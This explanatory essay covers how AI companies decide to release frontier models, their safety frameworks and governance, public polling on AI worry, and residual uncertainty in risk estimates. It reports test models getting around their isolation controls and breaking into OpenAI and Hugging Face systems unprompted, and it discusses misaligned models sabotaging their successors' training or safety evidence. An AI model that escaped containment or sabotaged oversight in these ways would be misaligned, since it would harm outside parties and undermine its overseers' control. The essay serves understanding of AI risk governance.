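# Public Nervousness and Acknowledged Uncertainty Before a Major AI Deployment

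## How an AI company decides to release a model

Before an AI company releases a very capable new model, its staff test what the model can do, build safeguards against the worst uses of it, and estimate how much danger remains. They still cannot know how the release will turn out, because users will try things that no tester tried, and customers will connect the model to tools that did not exist during the tests. The company's leaders must decide despite this uncertainty, sometimes with government officials watching, and then explain the decision to people who may be far more nervous than they are.

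A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and its generality is a large part of what makes a release hard to judge. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most risk-management standards for AI predate such systems and suit narrow AI, which does one job. The maker of an infusion pump can list what the pump is for and how a nurse might misuse it. A frontier model is used by lawyers, schoolchildren and programmers, and its abilities vary with the prompt and with any software a customer attaches. The paper also notes that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

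People call a deployment "transformative" when they expect it to change the economy, science or the balance of power on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution, but there is no agreed test for this. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets a similar but narrower threshold. It covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic measures only AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. That means two years' progress in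 one, which is harder to reach than doubling each researcher's output. Because the threshold concerns only research, a model could disrupt a whole industry without coming close to it.

### From training to general release

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Engineers first train the model to predict text. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. Many of those tasks involve writing and running code, so a model can act on real computers long before any customer uses it.

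An AI model can harm outsiders during testing, before the company has decided to release it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a case from the summer of 2026. The company was running internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards, so that testers could see their full abilities. The models got around the controls isolating them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal use, which it considered the riskiest work. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

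Next, employees use the model for their own work, such as programming or running experiments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal use as a separate stage with its own precautions. It describes sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model, and protection against misuse at scale once outsiders do. The concern specific to internal use is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or takes actions its makers did not intend. A misaligned model that does much of an AI company's work could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage to come mainly from internal use. Such damage might also be hard to undo, since it may go unnoticed.

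After that, the company may give chosen partners access. This is a form of staged release, in which a few users get the model first, or everyone gets it with some abilities restricted, and the company widens access later while watching for abuse. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's main set of safety rules, includes tools for this stage such as identity checks, usage limits, and special terms for trusted users. Starting with few users limits the harm from misuse, but it also limits how much the company learns about what a large and inventive public would try.

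General release takes two forms, which differ greatly in how far the company can reverse them. With hosted access, the model stays on computers the company controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The company can then ban an account, add a filter or switch the model off. That stops further use, but it doesn't recover stolen data or remove anyone's knowledge of a method of attack. With open weights, the company publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can copy them, train the safeguards out and run the result on private machines. The company can't recall the model after that. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, which is why company safety rules devote so much space to computer security. OpenAI counts releasing an existing model's weights as a change that can call for a new safety review, and it wants its testers to retrain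 such a model beforehand, as an attacker would.

### How a capability threshold works

A company's rules for releasing a model are in its safety framework, a document that describes the dangers it watches for and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. The core of a safety framework is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, written down in advance, at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt.

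OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability in its models: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the acceleration of AI research. To qualify for tracking, a danger must, among other things, be measurable, be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and cause harm that is either immediate or irremediable. The harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each kind of ability has two levels. A model at the High level significantly worsens existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

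A model with access to tools reaches the Critical level for cyberattack if, without human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls fit for the Critical level.

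That is more exact than most promises about AI, but someone must still decide how many systems count as "many" and how strong a defense makes one "hardened". The company begins with automated tests, setting in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It can follow these with slower work, such as having experts attack the system or commissioning laboratory studies from outsiders. It bases its final decision on all the evidence. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to bring out its abilities. It therefore applied the rule to Astra, a model it had yet to release, without being certain that Astra had reached the Critical level, and reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule that level out.

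AI companies can change the release rules they write for themselves. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. According to GovAI, the original committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has listed what it plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it declines to commit to alone. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest models.

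OpenAI adopted a related clause in April 2025. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. Sharon Goldman and Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported mixed reactions. Some safety experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories, while Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, read the clause as an admission that competitive pressure governs its decisions. The argument about rivals is a strong one, because a company that halts alone does not reduce the danger from other companies' models. But such a clause lets the company judge both its rival's safeguards and its own effect on total risk, and it must make those judgments when it has the most to gain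 from a release.

### What the deciders read

Before a major release, OpenAI collects the test results in an internal Capabilities Report. If the model has reached a threshold, an internal Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk, meaning the chance and size of the harm that remains despite the safeguards.

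The public learns about a model's tests, risks and safeguards from the system card the company publishes with it. But in April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Fortune noted that other companies had published their reports months late or not at all.

A system card covers one model on one occasion. Anthropic also publishes a report every three to six months that makes the case for how much risk all its models pose together, including powerful ones that only its own staff use. Its policy calls for the company to state the risk left after safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify it, and admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it seems to add little to the risk from rival models. If a new internal model poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones, the company has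 30 days from that finding to publish an analysis, and the model may be in use in the meantime.

OpenAI has begun to move safety paperwork even earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's stated aspiration is for these documents to become safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

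All these papers come from the company that wants to release the model, so outside review matters. Anthropic requires it when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The reviewers see a nearly complete text, may have no financial interest in the company, and have 30 days to comment in public. Executives can currently approve a report before those comments arrive, but Anthropic hopes to have the full review done before its board sees the report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

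### Who gives the go-ahead

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides whether to release a model and accept the remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reads the internal reports and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reject their advice. Under OpenAI's rules, leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

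At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the safety policy, make the decision. They send it, along with the risk report and internal criticism of the report, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that also approves the choice of outside reviewers and can request a review itself. When the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rival models pose anyway, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

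In both companies, an executive who is also responsible for the firm's commercial success normally makes the final decision. This arrangement creates an obvious conflict of interest, but it also makes one identifiable person accountable for the decision, which a committee vote might not.

Governments have so far had more influence over what AI companies document than over whether they release a model. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI keeps a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal duties. Officials may also test a model before release, as OpenAI planned for Astra.

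### Why the question became pressing in 2026

As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, even without safeguards, in the areas of danger it tracked. Once models can do serious damage, that confidence has to come from the safeguards and from people's estimates of how well they work. The change became visible over a few months in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. On August 7, OpenAI made its announcement about Astra, and on August 18 it disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and described the safeguards planned for its release. Public alarm about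 AI was rising sharply that month.

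## Nervousness: who is worried, and about what

The word "nervous" can describe at least four attitudes toward a new AI model: a feeling of concern, an estimate of how likely harm is, a wish for a slower pace, and distrust of the people in charge. Headlines often swap one for another. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a Politico poll in which most Americans said AI could destroy humanity. People can hold that belief without feeling terrified, just as most drivers know a crash could kill them.

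The reason for people's worry matters to a company about to release a model. More safety tests may lower someone's estimate of the danger, but they won't reassure a person who distrusts the company running them. They also don't address the concern of a person who wants AI to slow down because it threatens jobs.

### How the four attitudes come apart

Pollsters in the United States asked about all four attitudes in 2026. In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 29 to June 1, 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Only 22% of the same respondents agreed with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone on Earth, while half disagreed. Even if everyone who agreed with Yudkowsky also objected to the pace, at least 43% of Americans objected to the pace without accepting his claim.

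Some people expect AI to cause disaster but don't rank it among their top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from May 29 to June 3. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue, and about 2% did both. So roughly two-thirds of the voters who named AI as a top issue did not expect it to cause extinction. The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement, because a voter limited to two choices may sincerely fear extinction and still pick rent and health care.

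Distrust can also stand alone. In a poll that Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on September 30, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but only 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. At least 21% therefore distrusted the leaders without expecting AI to harm them on balance. Optimists can want tighter control too. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 43% of the people who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country still said that the government had done too little to regulate it. (Only about 90 of the 1,330 respondents were that optimistic, so the 43% is a rough figure.)

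Worry also predicts little about what a person will do. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% of American adults said that AI products made them nervous, and the same share expected to use AI tools more in future. At least 26% must have said both. In August 2026, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that half of Americans were worried about AI, as were 48% of those who used it every day.

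Poll data is harder to find on people who trust the makers of AI and still think the danger is high, but the combination is familiar from medicine. A patient can completely trust a surgeon and know that one in ten people die during the operation.

### What people expect to go wrong

Most of the harms Americans expect from AI concern daily life rather than extinction. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults, conducted between mid-June and mid-July 2026, on the effects they expected from AI over the next ten years. 69% expected a negative impact on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs and 51% on the accuracy of news and information. Medical research was the main exception. When the center asked about it in the spring, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one.

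People also tend to expect AI to harm others more than themselves. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Similarly, in the Economist/YouGov poll, 41% expected AI to have mostly negative effects on the economy and 17% mostly positive ones, but respondents were almost evenly divided over how it would affect them personally.

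When Quinnipiac University asked in September which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, often with access to software tools.) This matters for releases because a model could pass every test for the dangers that OpenAI tracks without easing the public's worries about privacy, children and jobs. OpenAI might reasonably answer that those harms are less severe or are for legislatures to deal with, but then it should not expect good results on its own tests to calm people worried about something else.

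Many Americans distrust both businesses and political parties to handle AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken from September 24 to 28. In that poll, 39% said neither party could do a good job of handling AI, while 23% said the Democrats would handle it better and 21% said the Republicans would. About 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI.

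People with so little faith in politicians can still consistently want more regulation, because they may want someone independent of both the companies and the political parties to check the companies' work. Quinnipiac University asked about *independent* safety standards, and 86% of adults supported making companies meet them even if that slowed AI down.

### Before and after the alarm of September 2026

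In September there were public warnings about rogue AI agents and an argument over whether safety should come before the economic race with China. The best way to check whether the public then became much more frightened is to compare answers to the same question, or nearly the same one, from before and after.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) provides the earliest 2026 figure on the pace of AI. The table lists it alongside later polls and two questions about harm. All samples are of US adults.

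| What the pollster asked | Source | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | National | 63% too quickly |
| A similar question | YouGov | May 9–11 | National | 71% too quickly |
| A similar question | YouGov | May 29–June 1 | National | 65% too quickly |
| The same, about AI in the US | Labow | September 24–28 | 2,140 | 64% too quickly |
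| Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 | 55% more harm |
| The same | Quinnipiac University | Published September 30 | National | 53% more harm |
| What will AI's impact on the US be over ten years? | Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20 | 1,330 | 42% negative |
| The same | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | 39% negative |

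The totals barely moved. Quinnipiac's two-point fall is well within the margin of error, and the September figure on pace is almost the same as February's. Opinion had soured earlier. In April 2025, 44% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected more harm than good, so most of the rise came before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 and before the break-in at Hugging Face that July. In Gallup's polling, the share who thought AI did more harm than good also rose, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but this only returned it to about its 2023 level.

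Some September polls asked different questions from the earlier ones, so their higher figures may not show a rise in concern. TechSpot (2026) reported that in Pew's survey of June 22–28, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. A CNN poll in September found three-quarters more fearful than hopeful about AI's rapid growth, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026). Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, but CNN seems to have offered no such option. 김 (2026), in *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*, reports that CNN polled 1,206 adults on September 16–17. On a related question, about AI one day surpassing human intelligence, 88% were concerned and 12% excited, leaving no one in between. Without Pew's middle group, 85% of those who took a side in June were more concerned than excited, so the two polls are compatible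 with no rise at all.

The same caution applies to Quinnipiac's most striking number from September, that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People can be somewhat concerned about a danger they consider quite unlikely, and many are when the danger is that large. The 73% therefore doesn't show that fear of extinction had tripled since the spring, when 22% agreed with Yudkowsky.

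Opinions can also shift while the total stays flat. In the late-spring Economist/YouGov poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Different pollsters sort people into parties differently, so this is only a hint that the parties were moving apart. The Annenberg center has firmer evidence about individuals because it interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys. The correlation between their first and second answers on AI's expected impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same relative position. A fair number of people had shifted, but their shifts roughly canceled out.

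In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while forecasts of AI's effect on the country held steady. Jain thinks opinion on AI could change quickly once a danger stops being theoretical, and compares it to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did little to predict how much the ruling would hurt Republicans. The data-center figures fit this view, as does the response in September, when people heard frightening warnings but most saw no change in their own lives. The September polls were all taken within weeks of the alarm, though, so they can't rule out a slower effect.

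It is harder to tell whether AI had become more important to voters. In CNN's September poll, 64% of registered voters said that AI and data centers would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress. In June, only 6% had put AI among their top two issues, but the figures aren't directly comparable because voters can rate any number of issues as very important.

### Why "slow it" wins and "stop it" loses

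Quinnipiac University asked people which of four options for what American AI companies should do came closest to their own view. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) also found that most Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it, though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

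Part of the explanation is that people who want a stop would presumably prefer a slowdown to business as usual. A yes-or-no question about slowing down should therefore get support both from them and from people who want only a slowdown, or about 77% on Quinnipiac's figures. Only the stricter group would support a stop. When a poll offers both options, some people who might have accepted a stop as the only remedy also choose the slowdown instead.

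Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) offers some evidence for that last point. It surveyed 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until its developers prove it safe. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, campaigns for limits on advanced AI, which may have influenced the choice of questions. Still, the result suggests that a stop can win majority support if it comes with a condition for starting again. Proof of safety sounds like a reasonable thing to ask of any product, but how demanding it is depends entirely on what counts as proof, and few respondents can have had a standard in mind.

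"Slow down" is even vaguer, which helps it attract support. A person worried about jobs can read it as time to retrain, a person worried about extinction as time for safety research, and a person who enjoys using AI as a delay of a month or two. Stopping has an obvious downside for anyone who expects medical advances or already relies on AI at work, which includes most Americans. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, similarly argued that support for a universal basic income in polls means little until people know whether the payment is $15,000 or $50,000. No pollster in this group asked people whether they would accept a two-year delay to a cancer drug, or a Chinese lead, in return for slower AI. The polls therefore show broad support for some delay, but not how long a delay people would accept.

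### How the question shapes researchers' answers

Experts' answers are as sensitive to the wording of a question as the public's. Two polls of the public, taken within two weeks of each other, show the effect. In March, Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were about AI, and 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned. From March 31 to April 2, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of words and asked them to select all that described how they felt about advances in AI. Only 47% chose "concerned", while 54% chose "cautious" and 38% "skeptical". Quinnipiac asked people to rate their concern, whereas YouGov's respondents had to pick the word from a list and could choose a milder one.

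Surveys of AI researchers differ in the same way, but by more. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey used closed questions. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

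A team at University College London took the opposite approach. In the summer of 2024 it asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and it published the findings in March 2026. People answering an open question write about what comes to mind first. Somebody who works on hiring software will probably write about bias, and may never mention extinction even if they would put its probability at 5% when asked. Closed questions have the opposite problem, because people have to give a number for something they may not have thought about recently. Since open questions measure priorities and closed questions measure estimates, a researcher can answer both honestly and still seem to hold different views in each.

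Even small changes to a closed question can matter. AI Impacts asked another group of its researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so its probability should be no higher than that of the disaster overall. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, probably because describing a particular path to disaster makes it easier to imagine. The survey's forecasts of progress varied even more with the wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but put the same chance of fully automating every *occupation* at 2116.

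The numbers are still useful. Under every wording, a large minority of respondents put the chance of catastrophe far above what anyone would accept from a bridge or an airliner. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and their answers predate all the models whose release was in dispute in 2026, so the results are best read as a record of what the field thought in 2023.

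### What insiders' worry is evidence of

In 2026, many AI company employees, the people best placed to judge their companies' unreleased models, were uneasy. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On November 24, Axios reported that some employees thought their companies' unreleased models were unsafe to release.

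The letter and the Axios report offer different kinds of evidence. People who signed the letter were expressing a wish about policy. One signer may think catastrophe is more likely than not, while another may put it at 1% and want a way to stop just in case. The employees in the Axios report were judging particular models, which is much closer to what a company's leaders have to decide.

The argument for taking insiders seriously is that they know things outsiders don't. They can use a model for weeks before anyone else sees it, and they know which tests the company ran in a hurry and which worrying results it explained away. For example, only people inside OpenAI could have noticed the gap in the company's monitoring before the break-in at Hugging Face. Speaking up may also hurt insiders, particularly if they own shares that a delayed release would make less valuable.

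How much employees' worry should change an outsider's mind depends on how many of them would worry even if the model were safe. Suppose 60% of a company's staff would worry about a dangerous model and 40% would worry about a safe one. Hearing that one randomly chosen employee is worried would then multiply the odds of danger by 60/40, or 1.5, raising a 10% chance that the model is dangerous to about 14%. Ten worried employees who had each reached their view independently would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, raising the same 10% chance to about 87%.

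The usual objections to insiders' testimony are objections to parts of that calculation. Ten employees who speak to a reporter are not a random sample. In a company of several thousand, a reporter could probably find ten people worried about any model, however safe, so we need to know what proportion of employees are worried. The letter's 1,100 signatures present the same problem, because we don't know how many employees read it and declined to sign. Some people also took jobs at AI companies because they thought AI was dangerous, which would raise the level of worry there whatever the models were like.

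Worried employees may not have formed their views independently, because many AI safety researchers read the same essays and know the same people. If ten employees are worried because they all found the same memo convincing, their agreement adds little to what the memo's author already told us. In that case, it makes sense to read the memo and assess its argument.

The third objection is that fear is good for business. A warning that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is, and strict rules can favor the big companies that can afford to comply with them. I think this objection is stronger against a chief executive's speech than against an anonymous employee's complaint. Commercial interests also give employees reasons to keep quiet, including confidentiality agreements, career prospects and the value of their shares, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence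 that a model is safe.

Polls of the public are similarly mixed on whether people more familiar with AI worry about it more. In Quinnipiac's March survey, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, against 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But in Annenberg's summer survey, only 29% of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, against 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because Quinnipiac's respondents rated their own knowledge, and people who expect AI to do harm may avoid using it for that reason.

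The public is the best authority on some questions, such as what risks it will accept and whom it trusts to manage them, but it has no special insight into whether a model can break into a power grid. Employees may know a great deal about the model and its safeguards but very little about how a hospital will use it or how its release will affect the job market. Their worries are most useful when they are about something specific that somebody else can check, such as a skipped test or a filter that is easy to get around. A reviewer can then investigate without having to judge the employee's motives or state of mind.

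## Residual uncertainty: what preparation leaves unknown

Even if a company investigates every specific worry its employees raise about a new model and fixes every fault it finds, its leaders still face residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. They also face residual uncertainty, meaning everything they still don't know after preparing, including whether their estimate of the residual risk is right.

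Doctors may know a patient's risk precisely or have barely measured it. If ten million people have had a vaccine and 100 of them had a dangerous reaction, the next patient's risk is about one in 100,000, and there is little left to learn about it. If 300 people have taken a new drug and none had a dangerous reaction, the risk is much less certain. A drug that harms one patient in 100 would still get through a trial of that size without a dangerous reaction about 5% of the time, so the new drug's risk could be lower than the vaccine's or a thousand times higher.

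Reducing residual risk doesn't always reduce residual uncertainty. A new filter may block most dangerous requests to a model before anyone knows how the filter itself fails. Conversely, thorough testing may replace an optimistic guess about the risk with a higher but more reliable estimate.

Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, apply both ideas to robots that keep learning after they leave the laboratory. They argue that society can accept some misalignment if the residual risk is limited and justified, and if people can still revise their assessment of it. The last condition matters because the assessment may be wrong.

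### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some uncertainty comes from chance. A company might know that one user in a million will try to sabotage a water plant and still not know whether anyone will try this week. More research doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, but the company can limit the damage any one user can do.

Other uncertainty is about quantities that engineers can identify but haven't measured precisely. For example, they may not know how often a filter misses a request for attack code, but they know roughly how to measure that rate. With time and money, they can usually narrow the range of estimates.

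Hazards that nobody has listed are harder to deal with, because there is nothing yet to measure. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish ordinary uncertainties from "unknowns", such as what a robot will learn, what people will use it for and how its arrival will change the places where it works. They doubt that imagined scenarios solve the problem, since nobody knows how probable the scenarios are. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, they want developers to write out each step from a source of danger to the eventual harm and estimate how likely each one is. This can expose an overlooked step, but it can't guarantee that the list of scenarios is complete.

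Finally, the reasoning behind a risk estimate may itself be mistaken, a problem called argument failure. An overlooked hazard, a wrong theory or an arithmetic error can cause it. Argument failure is easy to leave out because the people making the estimate believe their own reasoning.

### The arithmetic of argument failure

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what argument failure does to very small probabilities. Suppose experts calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Strictly, they have calculated the chance of the catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. To get the chance that matters to everyone else, one has to add the cases in which the argument is unsound:

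P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Here X is the catastrophe, and A means the argument is sound. The first term is the experts' figure multiplied by the chance that their argument is sound. The second term is the chance that it is unsound multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that case.

Suppose the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and catastrophe happens anyway is just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe happens is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

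Careful arguments may fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. Physicists may do better, but Ord and colleagues doubt that anyone's arithmetic is many orders of magnitude more reliable than that of hospital staff, who get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time.

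"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into theory, model and calculation, any of which can fail. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody then knew that radioactive decay also heats the Earth. A model is the simplified picture of a particular case to which people apply the theory, and it fails if they leave out something that matters. An error in calculation lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

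The correction matters most when the experts' figure is tiny. If they put the chance of disaster at 10%, an extra 0.001% makes no practical difference. When their estimate is very high, the correction lowers it, because most errors in such an estimate would mean that disaster is less likely than they thought.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of American physicists met in Berkeley to discuss a hydrogen bomb, which would use the heat of an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei. Edward Teller asked whether that heat might also fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion released enough energy to set off more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Nautilus, the two men feared that Germany would build the bomb first, so they decided to keep working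 on it while trying to quantify the danger.

The question was whether burning air would gain energy faster than it lost it. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless they collide at very high speed. Each fusion can release 17.7 million electronvolts, a large amount for a single nuclear reaction. The fast nuclei then pass energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that air is transparent to those X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating more nitrogen.

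Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, made an early calculation and found ignition of the atmosphere extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski later did more detailed work, and in 1946, a year after the first atomic test, he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report. For each temperature, they calculated the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which they called the "safety factor". A ratio above 1 meant the reaction would die out. It stayed above 1 at every temperature, although it fell to about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to anywhere near that temperature.

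The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, because nobody had measured it. They knew which quantity they were missing, and they dealt with the gap by choosing a value that was almost certainly too high. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the rate, without telling the experimenters what the measurement was for. The results showed that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed, which strengthened the report's conclusion.

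Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were still not completely sure of their reasoning. They allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable". Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, criticizes how the project handled the question during the war. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists badly wanted the bomb to work. Ord suggests that the project could have assigned one team to argue as strongly as possible against proceeding, and another to analyze the problem separately.

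### The disputed three in a million

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

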